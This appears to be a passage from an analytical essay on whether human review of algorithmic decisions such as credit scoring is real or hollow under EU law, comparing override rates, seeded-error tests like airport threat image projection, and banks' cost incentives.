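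Competence has a smaller effect on the second failure, in which a reviewer notices an error but defers to the system. A reviewer who feels unqualified may defer because the software seems more expert, so greater knowledge could make her more willing to object. But the Polish advisers had practical reasons to defer, including the extra work and the ministry's scrutiny. The AI Act's requirements for authority and support and the Platform Work Directive's protection from reprisal address such pressures more directly than any requirement for knowledge.

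The rules give the least attention to the third failure, overriding a correct output. The AI Act warns about relying too much on a system, but the judges in Green's review and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment often rejected advice that would have improved their decisions. The same may happen with language models. *AI Consilium* reports that in one randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, although the model performed strongly by itself, so the physicians apparently did not always recognise its good answers.

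Training that only warns against over-reliance could make this third failure more common. A loan employee who learns that software makes mistakes, but not which ones, may start to override scores at random or according to her own prejudices. She would look independent, but some applicants would be worse off. This is a reason to teach reviewers about specific faults, such as the software's treatment of withdrawn bills, and to tell them afterwards which of their overrides were right.

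### From experiments to daily work

Wrong advice consistently made professionals less accurate in the experiments, across enough specialties and designs for the effect to be credible. Its size is much less certain. Errors were unusually common in the mammogram experiment, at 12 in 40, and the researchers had first built up trust with ten correct suggestions. The lung pathology trial, with errors in 2.3% of readings, is closer to everyday review of a good system.

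It's hard to predict whether rare errors make reviewers better or worse. A system that is nearly always right deserves more trust, but a reviewer who rarely finds an error may stop looking. If the bank's software were wrong as often as the lung model, a loan employee reviewing 60 files a day would see only one or two wrong scores. Unless somebody later told her which scores were wrong, she might work for months without learning that she had missed any.

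Daily work adds pressures that most experiments leave out. The radiologists and physicians could disagree with the advice without having to write a justification, fall behind on a quota or worry about a manager. The Polish advisers faced at least two of these pressures. Laboratory results therefore probably underestimate how often reviewers notice a problem but still defer to the system.

Other differences favour real reviewers. They can ask a colleague, request a missing document or phone the applicant, and they may take more care with a real person's loan than with a simulated case. The child-welfare staff in Allegheny County corrected many errors in real cases. Since reviewers can do better or worse in practice than in the laboratory, an organisation can't apply an error rate from a medical experiment to its own reviewers.

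There is also little evidence about the decisions these laws mostly cover. Most of the experiments that measured errors involved doctors, and the main experiment with lenders measured discrimination in a game, not mistakes in loan files. None of these experiments trained a randomly chosen group of reviewers on a system's known faults and then compared how many rare errors they and untrained reviewers caught under an ordinary workload. That comparison would most directly test the laws' assumption about training.

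## What data would reveal a hollow review?

Organisations can detect hollow reviews much better with seeded errors, which are known wrong outputs placed among real cases, than with the override rate, which is the share of a system's outputs that reviewers change or reject. Reviewers who catch nearly every error can have the same override rate as reviewers who miss most of them. No other figure that organisations routinely collect can reveal a hollow review by itself either. EU law has detailed rules for seeded-error tests in airport security, but neither the GDPR nor the AI Act expressly requires them for reviewers of decisions about loans, jobs or benefits.

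### Two banks with the same override rate

Three quantities determine the override rate:

- e, the share of the system's outputs that are wrong;
- h, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers overturn; and
- f, the share of correct outputs that reviewers overturn.

The wrong outputs that reviewers overturn make up e × h of all outputs. Correct outputs make up 1 − e of the total, so the ones that reviewers overturn by mistake make up (1 − e) × f. Together:

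override rate = e × h + (1 − e) × f

Suppose Alder Bank's software is wrong in 1% of cases, and its employees overturn 90% of the wrong outputs and 0.1% of the correct ones. Birch Bank's software is wrong in 5% of cases, and its employees overturn 18% of the wrong outputs and 0.1% of the correct ones. Both banks have an override rate of about 1%.

| Per 10,000 outputs | Alder Bank | Birch Bank |
|---|---|---|
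| Wrong outputs | 100 | 500 |
| Wrong outputs that employees overturn | 90 | 90 |
| Correct outputs that employees overturn | about 10 | about 10 |
| All overrides | about 100 | about 100 |
| Wrong outputs that employees let through | 10 | 410 |

An applicant who receives a wrong output has a nine in ten chance of having it corrected at Alder and less than a one in five chance at Birch, where the review is nearly hollow. A regulator who asked only for override rates would see no difference between the two.

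Examining the overrides more closely wouldn't help either. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a paper about what it calls "fictional human oversight", proposes measuring whether a review is real by factors such as the quality of overrides, how often reviewers escalate cases, and reports of near misses. But at both banks, about 90 of every 100 overrides are right. The banks differ in how many wrong outputs their employees confirmed. In a random sample of 500 confirmed outputs from each bank, a thorough auditor could expect to find about 21 errors at Birch and one or none at Alder. The EDPS checklist recommends auditing a fixed share of decision logs, for example 10%, and including different kinds of outcome. To expose Birch, the sample must include decisions in which the employee agreed with the software.

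Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence, and its override rate has the same ambiguity. The EDPS cites an external audit that found that officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. If officers rarely overturned correct assessments, a 5% override rate would fit either a system that is wrong in 5% of cases and officers who catch 90% of its errors, or a system that is wrong in 30% of cases and officers who catch 15% of them.

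A high override rate is also hard to interpret, because it may come from attentive reviewers, from reviewers who distrust good software, or from software so poor that, in the EDPS's view, the organisation shouldn't be using it.

The formula also covers only the outputs that reach a reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI in public services, argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reviewers see, although it did not test any reviewers. If Alder's software sent only half of its wrong outputs to an employee and released the rest directly, employees who catch 90% of the errors they see would correct 45% of all errors.

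### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

If each bank planted 100 wrong outputs among its ordinary files, Alder's employees would overturn about 90 and Birch's about 18. Because every planted output is wrong, the share that employees overturn is a direct estimate of h, and the bank doesn't need to know how often its software errs.

Chance affects these counts. If Alder's employees really catch 90% of such errors, they would catch between 84 and 95 in about 95 of every 100 tests of this size. Birch's employees would catch between 11 and 26. These ranges are so far apart that chance almost certainly doesn't explain the difference between the banks. But the ranges are accurate only if each seeded error is an independent trial, so the results are less certain when a test uses many similar errors or only two or three employees.

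Ten seeded errors are too few to judge one employee. Someone who catches half of all errors in the long run could easily catch only two of the ten, or as many as eight. Halving the uncertainty about an employee's catch rate takes four times as many seeded errors.

The bank could instead wait for natural errors, but this takes much longer. An Alder employee who reviews 60 files a day would need about 167 working days to encounter 100 such errors, and an auditor would have to re-examine all 10,000 files to identify them.

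A good test also includes outputs that the bank knows to be correct, because an employee who overturned everything would catch every seeded error. Precisely measuring f, the rate at which employees overturn correct outputs, takes many more cases. If employees overturn none of 1,000 correct outputs, the true value of f could still be as high as about 0.3%.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts empirical tests of this kind with checklists. A checklist might cover training for overseers, information about automation bias and a stop button. Alder and Birch could both tick every item. Testing what overseers detect would reveal the difference, but such tests cost more, require research skills and may yield results that don't apply to another workplace. Nobody has settled how often an organisation should repeat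 them, for example after a software update or a change of staff.

Langer and his co-authors suggest running an empirical test if a checklist's result isn't clear enough. That would save money but miss Birch, whose checklist looks clear. A small seeded test at every organisation, with a larger one where the results are poor, would be more likely to catch Birch.

Some decisions also have no agreed right answer. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that a system can't satisfy all at once. Everyone would call it a mistake to count two withdrawn phone bills in a score, so a bank can plant that error more easily than a wrong judgement about how much debt is too much for a particular family.

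### How airports do it

Airport security staff look at X-ray images of thousands of harmless bags and must notice the rare dangerous one. Threat image projection inserts a fictional weapon or bomb into some of these images without warning. The EDPS presents this technique as a model for keeping the overseers of automated decisions attentive.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) contains detailed rules for the technique. The version that applied in January 2020, since replaced by later amendments, required the system to place threats at varying positions without hinting that one was coming. The screener then saw a message after a hit, a miss, or a reaction to an image into which the system had projected nothing, so the results covered both missed threats and possible false alarms. Each screener logged in with a personal identifier, and the system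 had to be able to store individual results for at least 12 months.

The rules also limited the operator's control over the test. Only authorised people could manage the settings, and a public authority had to check regularly that the fictional threats were realistic and up to date. In the United Kingdom, the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library* provides the fictional images for screening equipment, so airports do not have to create their own.

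### Why seeded errors are harder to use in decisions about people

A fictional bomb disappears from the screen once the screener responds, and the passenger's bag moves on. If a bank changed a real applicant's correct approval to a refusal to test an employee, and the employee missed it, the applicant would be wrongly refused unless someone else caught the error. Even if someone did, the test could delay a loan the applicant needed urgently.

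Fictional applicants avoid this harm but are harder to make convincing. An employee who phones one to ask about a bill will find nobody there, so the most careful employees are the most likely to recognise the test. Copies of closed files are more realistic, but the bank would be using a former applicant's personal data for a new purpose, which it must be able to justify. Either method also takes time from real applicants, since 100 seeded cases at eight minutes each take more than 13 hours to review.

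The EDPS recommends regularly testing operators with planted anomalies, but only where this doesn't harm individuals or the operators' performance. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests a similar test, "mystery shopping", in which the organisation deliberately introduces misleading data or outputs and checks whether reviewers disagree. It also proposes occasionally giving reviewers a case to decide without the algorithm. This would show whether they can still make the decision themselves, but not whether they do so when a score is on the screen.

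A seeded test also measures only the kinds of faults that somebody thought to plant. Suppose withdrawn bills cause 40% of the real errors at Alder and nobody there has noticed. Employees might catch 90% of the planted errors and 90% of similar real ones, but none of the errors from withdrawn bills. The test would show a catch rate of 90%, but employees would catch only 54% of all real errors.

Planting errors also means reviewers see errors more often. At Alder, planting 100 errors in 10,000 files would roughly double the number of wrong outputs. The EDPS notes that overseers become less vigilant when failures are rare, so reviewers may do better during the test than in an ordinary month. Planting errors all year avoids this difference and may also keep reviewers more alert.

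Employees may resent covert tests, especially if a missed error affects their pay. The bank could tell them in advance that it plants errors, without saying which ones, and report results by team. It would also need to plant enough errors per team for the results to be meaningful.

### Changing only the score

Another experiment doesn't require anyone to know the right decision. The bank could copy 200 closed files with scores near the usual minimum of 550 and assign the copies at random to two groups. Employees would see a score of 480 on the files in one group and 580 on those in the other, in place of the real scores. Because the assignment is random, a large difference in refusals must come mostly from the score.

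If employees refused 95 of the 100 files marked 480 and 20 of the 100 marked 580, the lower score would have raised the refusal rate by 75 percentage points, plus or minus about nine. This difference comes close to measuring what SCHUFA calls drawing "strongly" on a score.

The result would still need interpretation. A credit score helps predict repayment, so a careful employee should give it some weight, and no law specifies how much is too much. The experiment is most informative when the rest of the file clearly settles the decision. If employees approve a loan at 580 even though the file shows that the applicant can't afford it, they are probably not reading the file.

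### Signals in ordinary records

Most organisations will look first at data they already have, which may include software records of when an employee opened each document. If the bank refused an applicant and nobody had opened her file, the review was almost certainly hollow, even if the refusal was correct. A record that someone opened the file doesn't prove the review was genuine, because an employee can open a file and ignore it.

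Time per case can also reveal a hollow review without being able to prove a careful one. Nobody can read a 20-page file in ten seconds, but a file may stay open for half an hour while the employee is at lunch. An experienced employee may also need only a minute for a simple case. Averages hide the differences between cases. An employee with 60 files and eight hours could spend two minutes on each of 50 files and 38 minutes on each of the other ten, and still average eight minutes. That may be sensible if the ten files were the difficult ones. The EDPS recommends measuring reaction times, which are more useful alongside information about how difficult the files were.

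In a blind second review, a colleague decides the same case without knowing the first employee's decision. The EDPS calls this a parallel version of the four-eyes principle and contrasts it with a sequential version, in which the colleague checks a decision already made. As with two-person checks of biometric matches, both employees may still follow the software, so the bank should also hide the software's score from the colleague.

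Even then, agreement between the two employees can be misleading. If each refused 97% of applications at random, without reading them, they would agree about 94% of the time. An auditor should compare the observed agreement with this figure, not with zero. Two careful employees may also agree on a wrong refusal because the phone company's letter is missing from the file, or disagree because the case is close.

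Specific written reasons suggest a real review, but a language model can produce them from the file in seconds. The employee may also have come up with the reasons only after accepting the score. An auditor could compare the times of the note and the decision, and ask the employee to explain a few cases without the note.

Differences between reviewers can expose a problem if the bank distributes files at random. If one employee overrides 6% of outputs and a colleague overrides 0.1% of similar ones, they can't be applying the same standard. Smaller differences may be due to chance. With a true override rate of 1%, an employee who reviews 1,000 files would typically make between 4 and 17 overrides. If the bank gives one employee the harder cases, even a large difference may be justified. Similar rates aren't reassuring either, since everyone in an office may be approving outputs without judgement.

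The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens advises organisations to track complaints, objections and requests for human intervention. Appeals bring in new information, but only from people who suspect a mistake and have the time and confidence to challenge it. A customer who got a loan by mistake won't appeal. If few appeals succeed, the original reviews may be good, or both the original and appeal reviewers may be careless.

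*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a related measure for AI companies' own research. Companies would record defects in AI-generated work, what kind of human review that work had gone through, how serious each defect was and how long it took to discover. A bank could do the same with its loan decisions, but it would discover wrongful approvals much more easily than wrongful refusals. A bad loan eventually shows up as missed payments, while an applicant who was wrongly refused never gets the chance to repay, so nothing in the bank's records exposes the mistake. If employees received feedback only on discovered errors, they would learn to refuse more people.

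### When does review make decisions more accurate?

Even an active review can make decisions worse. Without reviewers, a share e of decisions is wrong. Reviewers remove e × h of these errors and add (1 − e) × f new ones by overturning correct outputs. If all errors count equally, review therefore improves accuracy only if:

e × h > (1 − e) × f

Alder's employees easily meet this condition, since they remove 90 errors in 10,000 outputs and add about ten. If they became more suspicious of the software and overturned 1% of correct outputs instead of 0.1%, they would still remove 90 errors but would add 99. The outputs would then contain 109 errors, compared with 100 without review. The override rate would nearly double, from 1% to 1.9%, which a regulator might take as a sign of more serious review.

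The condition becomes harder to meet as software improves. The table assumes that reviewers continue to overturn 90% of wrong outputs.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors that reviewers remove per 10,000 outputs | Share of correct outputs they can overturn before review does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 450 | 4.7% |
| 1% | 90 | 0.91% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 0.09% |

If software makes a tenth as many errors, reviewers have to overturn correct outputs about a tenth as often. They may not, because their reasons for overturning correct outputs, such as sympathy for an applicant or excessive faith in their own judgement, don't disappear when the software improves. Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, because those errors may be less obvious and people pay less attention when errors are rare.

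This isn't inevitable. An employee who overrides a score only when a document contradicts it may make very few mistaken overrides, however good the software is.

Some errors may also do more harm than others. Suppose the 90 errors that Alder's suspicious employees remove are all wrongful refusals and the 99 they add are all mistaken approvals. If a wrongful refusal does at least 1.1 times as much harm as a mistaken approval, the review is worth having on this measure. A bank and its applicants may disagree about that ratio.

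Review is meant to improve accuracy, but it can also give people a hearing and help protect their fundamental rights. A reviewer may notice that the software disadvantages one group even though it predicts well overall. The calculation also treats each case separately, so it leaves out improvements to the software itself. If one employee reports that the software counts withdrawn bills and the software company corrects the error, thousands of later applicants benefit without any override.

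### How to game an override target

If regulators treated low override rates as proof of hollow review, they might set a minimum rate, say 5%. To meet it, Birch would need 400 more overrides in every 10,000 outputs. If its employees overrode 400 at random from the outputs they now confirm, they would correct about 17 errors and create about 383 new ones.

Birch could also reach the target without harming anyone or improving a single review. It could raise the software's minimum score from 550 to 600 and tell employees to approve everyone who scored between the two. Each approval would count as an override, although the employees had only applied a second rule. The bank could also count corrections of misspelt addresses as overrides, or override only decisions on tiny loans, where a mistake costs little.

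Targets for the other measures would have similar weaknesses. Employees can leave files open to increase their recorded time, and a bank can reduce successful appeals by making it hard to appeal. If the bank designs its own seeded errors, it can make them very easy to catch or tell staff when to expect them.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens sets no target for the override rate and treats it as a starting point for further investigation. An auditor who finds an unusual rate could then check a sample of confirmed outputs or plant errors. An outsider who chooses the test cases and also counts mistaken overrides is harder to deceive than one who collects a single percentage. The airport rules have both features, since a public authority checks the test images and the system records reactions to images without a projected threat.

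### What the law makes organisations record

No EU record-keeping duty expressly covers the share of errors that reviewers catch. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically so that companies can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify who verified a match. A credit scoring log might therefore show that the software produced a score of 480 at 10:02 and that an employee confirmed the refusal at 10:03. It might not show whether she read the phone company's letter, particularly if the bank stores letters in a separate program.

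The six-month minimum storage period is also short. If a refused applicant complains after seven months, the bank may already have deleted the log, unless another law or its own policy required it to keep it.

Article 72 of the Act requires a provider to collect and analyse data on how its system performs after sale, so that the provider can assess whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Article 14 is one of these requirements, so a regulator could argue that the provider needs some evidence that people still oversee the system effectively. Error detection rates would be suitable evidence, but the Act doesn't name them, and the provider depends partly on its customers for the data.

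Before using a high-risk system, some deployers must also assess its impact on fundamental rights. This duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment must describe how the deployer will carry out human oversight, and the deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The authority therefore learns only what the bank plans to do, because no employee has reviewed a file yet. The GDPR's impact assessment has the same weakness, though a bank that tested its reviewers beforehand could include the test results. The GDPR doesn't generally require organisations to publish these assessments.

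The people affected can obtain even less. The GDPR gives the loan applicant access to her own personal data, which probably include any notes an employee wrote about her. Article 86 of the AI Act will give many people the right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Neither right covers the bank's override rate or its employees' results on seeded errors, because these figures concern the bank's reviews as a whole.

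Regulators can obtain much more. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can order an organisation to provide information, audit it, enter its premises and inspect its equipment. The authority could demand any existing timestamps, override figures and test results. It is less clear whether it could make a bank run a seeded test, but it can ask the bank to demonstrate compliance, which would be difficult without evidence.

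The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) asked the Dutch tax administration for a plan that included meaningful human intervention. The authority didn't have to prove first that any particular official had failed to review a file.

### The 2027 checks on recruitment software

Starting in 2027, data protection authorities in several countries will examine human involvement in hiring. On 11 November 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) chose automated decisions in recruitment as the topic of its sixth joint enforcement action, which national authorities can join voluntarily. The action will cover tools that screen candidates, whether or not they use AI, and will focus on the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access to information.

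According to the EDPB's *CEF 2026* (2026), a notice about the current joint action on transparency, the participating authorities' findings go into a consolidated report. The EDPB then adopts the report, allowing follow-up at national and EU level. Earlier actions covered cloud services in the public sector, data protection officers, the right of access and the right to erasure.

The AI Act's oversight duties for hiring systems won't apply until December 2027, so the authorities will have to rely mainly on the GDPR. Many employers will probably answer that a recruiter makes the final decision. The authorities could test this by asking for the records of a few hundred rejected candidates and checking how often anyone opened the CV before the rejection went out. This would find only the crudest hollow reviews. Where someone did open the CV, the authorities could ask recruiters to decide copies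 of the application with the match score removed or changed.

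## Do the rules give organisations a reason to keep review real?

The rules give organisations only a weak reason to keep review real, because careful review costs much more than token review and outsiders rarely discover the difference. Laws that exempt decisions with meaningful human involvement can even make it profitable to add a token reviewer. The AI Act offers no such exemption, but a bank can assign competent people to oversight and still save money by giving them too little time. Unannounced tests and caseload limits would give the bank a stronger reason to review carefully than further competence requirements would.

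### What a bank saves through hollow review

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a bank's software proposes 10,000 loan refusals a year, and the employees who review them cost €45 an hour. A careful review takes eight minutes and costs €6. A hollow one takes 20 seconds and costs €0.25. Careful review therefore costs the bank €60,000 a year and hollow review €2,500, a difference of €57,500.

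Careful review also earns the bank some money. If 1% of the proposed refusals are wrong and employees correct 90 of those 100, the bank makes 90 more good loans. At a profit of €300 each, they bring in €27,000. Hollow review is still €30,500 cheaper. (This leaves out correct refusals that employees overturn by mistake, which would make careful review look even worse to the bank.)

On cost alone, the bank would choose careful review only if:

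yearly chance of discovery × cost of discovery > €30,500

The cost of discovery includes any fine, the legal fees and the work of deciding the cases again.

| Cost to the bank if someone discovers the hollow review | Yearly chance of discovery at which careful review becomes cheaper |
|---|---|
| €500,000 | 6.1% |
| €1 million | 3.05% |
| €15 million | 0.2% |

This calculation leaves out the applicants' losses. If each of the 90 wrongly refused people paid €1,000 more for a loan elsewhere, they would lose €90,000 in total. Careful review would then be worth its cost to the bank and the applicants together, but not to the bank alone.

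The last row of the table uses the maximum fine that many companies face under the AI Act, and suggests that even a very small chance of discovery could be enough to keep review real. But a regulator would first have to prove a breach, and might then impose a far smaller fine. Even Uber's fine of almost €825 million was for decisions that, according to the regulators, involved no person. A fine like that gives companies a strong reason to include a person in the process, but much less reason to make sure that person properly reviews the decisions.

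A hollow review is unlikely to be discovered because it usually leaves the same records as a real one. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that a regulator can see only the procedure, such as whether the company assigned and trained a reviewer, and that this is a poor guide to whether the reviewer could really overrule the system. Bauer runs a compliance firm and the paper is mainly a theoretical model, but the Alder and Birch example supports the point.

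Reviewers make a similar calculation, so an employer can pay for careful review and not get it. *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) cites a warning by Sartor and Lagioia that people are unlikely to review a decision properly when the effort seems greater than the decision's importance to them. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a report by 404 Media that several contractors OpenAI used to grade its models' answers lost their jobs for having AI do the grading.

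### How a threshold rewards token review

The GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions creates a further incentive. Suppose one of its exceptions allows the bank to automate its refusals, and the required notices, explanations and human reviews on request cost €20,000 a year. The bank then has three options.

| The bank's choice | Yearly cost to the bank |
|---|---|
| Automate openly and provide the safeguards | €20,000 |
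| Have an employee confirm each refusal in 20 seconds | €2,500 |
| Review each refusal carefully | €33,000, after the profit from corrected refusals |

If the 20-second confirmation counts as human involvement, it is the cheapest way to comply, and the bank gains nothing by doing more. Green therefore argues that restrictions on "solely" automated decisions can encourage the superficial oversight they should prevent. The regulators' guidelines say that a token gesture doesn't count, but this helps only if someone can recognise one.

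If regulators could always tell whether review was real, this bank would automate its decisions openly, because careful review would still cost €13,000 more. Applicants might still be better off, since they would learn that software had refused them and could ask for a person. But in this example, stricter enforcement of the threshold would not add any careful reviews before refusals.

Lawmakers could instead reduce the reward for adding a reviewer. Lazcoz and de Hert want the GDPR's information rights to apply whether or not a person is meaningfully involved. The bank would have to provide the explanations in either case. The duty to carry out a data protection impact assessment already applies in both cases, because the relevant article omits the word "solely". Canada's privacy commissioner went further and, according to Green, dropped its call for a GDPR-style restriction.

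Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls systems in which people rubber-stamp the output "quasi-automation" and would apply the rules for full automation to them. Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising such systems. Most of these, including the reviewer's time, qualifications, support, information and authority, resemble the official guidance. Another is whether the reviewer has to adapt to the system, rather than the system serving the reviewer.

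The remaining criterion is the reviewer's legal liability if the system fails. The more liability the reviewer bears, the more likely it is that the organisation put them there to take the blame. A regulator could check this liability in contracts and disciplinary rules. Wagner also expects a reviewer with real authority to disagree regularly, but a low override rate is not reliable evidence that the review is a formality.

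### Can SCHUFA, the burden of proof or Article 26(2) change the calculation?

The SCHUFA ruling gives a credit agency some reason to ask how strongly lenders draw on its scores, and the agency could require careful review in its contracts. But the agency bears the cost of complying, while the bank keeps the €57,500 it saves by rushing its employees. The agency may also find it easier to rely on an exception than to supervise hundreds of lenders.

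A duty to prove that its review was real affects the bank more directly. Lazcoz and de Hert derive this duty from the GDPR's principle of accountability. They argue that human involvement is meaningful when the controller can show that this involvement contributes to lawful, fair and accurate processing. They would judge this across many decisions, because nobody can tell from a single decision whether automation bias affected the reviewer.

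However, a duty of proof mostly helps after someone has complained. Suppose the bank's reviews have a 0.5% chance of being challenged each year. If the new burden of proof raises the challenger's chance of winning from 20% to 80%, the yearly chance of discovery rises from 0.1% to 0.4%, still far below the 3.05% needed when discovery costs €1 million. Colorado's presumption that a score influenced the decision has the same limit if the attorney general rarely investigates.

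Article 26(2) of the AI Act avoids the threshold problem, because a token reviewer brings no exemption. But if the bank spends €5,000 a year on training to comply, it spends that whether its employees later take eight minutes per file or 20 seconds, so hollow review still saves as much money as before. A competence rule changes the bank's choice only if trained employees insist on working carefully, or if regulators enforce the "support" requirement in a way that gives employees more time.

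### How human oversight can protect a bad system

Some critics argue that oversight rules fail to prevent hollow review and also do harm. Green argues that they make flawed systems look safe, which helps organisations to introduce them.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects to this reasoning because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that isn't allowed to change any. Judges' discretion also doesn't make an inaccurate score more accurate.

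Better reviewers wouldn't fully answer this objection. If a system serves an unjust purpose, such as excessive surveillance, a reviewer who corrects its errors makes it more efficient and harder to oppose. Competence rules for reviewers apply only after an organisation has decided to use the system, and may draw attention away from that decision.

Human oversight can also shift blame from those who introduce a system to those who use it. After a facial recognition system wrongly matched a Black man in Detroit and police arrested him, the companies behind the technology blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated more carefully, but Green holds the police leadership and the companies more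 responsible because they chose to introduce such a system.

Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, much as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators made matters worse by shutting off emergency pumps. Early headlines mainly reported human error, although the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level and managers had not fixed a recurring problem with clogged filters.

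Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, not legal liability. The pattern isn't universal. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer, because investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became widely known.

Wagner's example of police checks on airline passengers is closer to the review of individual decisions. An algorithm suggests whom to search, and officers can in theory ignore it. Wagner thinks they hardly ever do, based partly on conversations with people who know the system. The officers are personally liable for mistakes, while the software's developers are not. A loan employee could be in a similar position if the bank gives her 20 seconds per file and then disciplines her when a newspaper reports the two mistaken phone bills.

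### The case for keeping a person

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, offers a reason for human review that doesn't depend on greater accuracy. Binns argues that only human judgement can provide individual justice, the idea that each case deserves to be assessed on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. A credit score does generalise from earlier cases, so even if it predicts well on average, a loan applicant may deserve to have somebody consider why her phone bills were unpaid.

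This argument supports human review only if the reviewer carefully considers the individual case. Binns also warns that organisations may apply human judgement unevenly. For instance, if a bank carefully reviewed only large loans, wealthier applicants would receive individual justice while poorer ones would be judged by a score alone.

Lazcoz and de Hert answer the criticism about blame by keeping responsibility with the controller. If an assessment finds that reviewers routinely follow the software or don't make decisions fairer or more accurate, the controller should redesign the process. If nothing makes the review meaningful, the controller may continue the process only under one of the GDPR's exceptions. Under this interpretation, a bank can't defend itself by blaming a careless employee, because the bank was responsible for discovering that the review wasn't meaningful.

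This approach is weak because the bank largely assesses itself. In the illustration, a bank that finds that its human review is not meaningful has to spend up to €57,500 more a year or give up the benefits of human involvement, so it has a reason not to look too closely. Lazcoz and de Hert acknowledge that these assessments are not a complete solution. They propose a trial-and-error approach and accept that the EU would need better remedies if meaningful involvement proved impossible.

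A further reply is that an accountable person can be valuable without often overruling the software. Baum and Laux argue that an overseer who watches and deliberately doesn't intervene is not idle, because she would have acted on a defective output. An employee who confirms 990 of 1,000 correct refusals after reading them gives those applicants some assurance, and can explain the refusals if they ask. But if she would have confirmed a wrong refusal too, her confirmation gives applicants false assurance, which is Green's objection.

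In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) examines reasons for the GDPR's restriction, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that the restriction has failed on all of them. Adam-Prassl wants laws to strengthen human agency in other ways, rather than rely only on a person in the loop. But the failure of one legal right doesn't show that human judgement is useless. The arguments of Binns and of Baum and Laux give organisations good reasons to pay for real review, but don't justify trusting a review that nobody has tested.

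### Competence that fades after appointment

A reviewer who starts out competent can lose that competence. If she always sees a score, she gets less practice in assessing a household budget herself. Her knowledge of the system can also become outdated, for example if an update changes how the software counts withdrawn bills.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows how serious the loss of practice can be. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to take control. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane crashed less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. Elish notes that the two junior pilots had mostly flown planes in which pilots monitor more than they steer, and that the resulting loss of skill may have been a major cause. The alarms and controls also confused them, so lack of practice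 alone doesn't explain the crash.

Article 26(2) of the AI Act can support a continuing duty, since an employee who has lost the necessary competence no longer meets the requirement. But the Act sets no interval for checking competence, and neither do the GDPR guidelines, the UK's definition, or the definitions in California's privacy regulations and Colorado's statute. The GDPR requires organisations to review their impact assessments when necessary, and at least when the risk changes, but doesn't mention retesting employees.

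Lazcoz and de Hert treat a reviewer's authority and competence as fairly static and ask for continuous assessment of the other parts of a review. That seems right for authority, which an organisation can set in a job description, but not for competence. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* proposes that organisations' measures and impact assessments include criteria for reviewers' competence, knowledge and even moral character. A bank could test competence and knowledge much more easily than moral character.

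Under EU aviation rules, airline pilots normally have to pass a proficiency check every six months, demonstrating normal, abnormal and emergency procedures. Airlines usually hold these checks in a simulator, where pilots can practise handling failures they may never meet in service. A pilot whose check has expired can't keep flying for the airline.

A bank could copy this by giving each employee 40 old files every six months. The employee would decide 20 without a score and 20 with one, and some of the scored files would contain faults that a recent update had introduced. At eight minutes per file, the test would take a little over five hours and cost about €240 in working time. It would contain too few errors to measure precisely what share of them she catches, but it could show that she no longer knew how to assess a budget.

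Periodic tests have limits even in aviation. Airlines already held them when Flight 447 crashed, and a test can only find the weaknesses it covers. People also know when an examiner is watching, so a careless loan employee could pass every six months and press "refuse" the next morning without opening a file. Retesting can keep competence from fading, but only tests hidden in ordinary work can show whether employees use it.

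### Proof before an organisation uses the system

Green would require government agencies to prove that human oversight works before using an algorithm for important decisions. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all, and some uses would be unacceptable however accurate the software was. For other uses, the role of people would depend on how much individual judgement the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the harm an error could do.

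| | Less trustworthy algorithm | More trustworthy algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Little need for individual judgement | Mainly or only people; the algorithm helps where research shows a benefit | Mainly or only the algorithm |
| Great need for individual judgement | Only people | Mainly or only people; the algorithm helps where research shows a benefit |

An agency that wants people to work with an algorithm would test them together. Researchers would start with members of the public in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then test the officials who will do the work. The agency would also need a plan for monitoring those officials afterwards, and would have to publish its evidence and get approval from the public or an elected body. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance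 technology.

This proposal would reverse the usual assumption by treating oversight as ineffective until the agency showed otherwise. It would also hold the agency's leaders responsible for choosing the system. But Green designed it for governments, and a bank has no equivalent of a city council to approve its software. A financial supervisor could examine the bank's evidence instead, but without the public debate Green wants.

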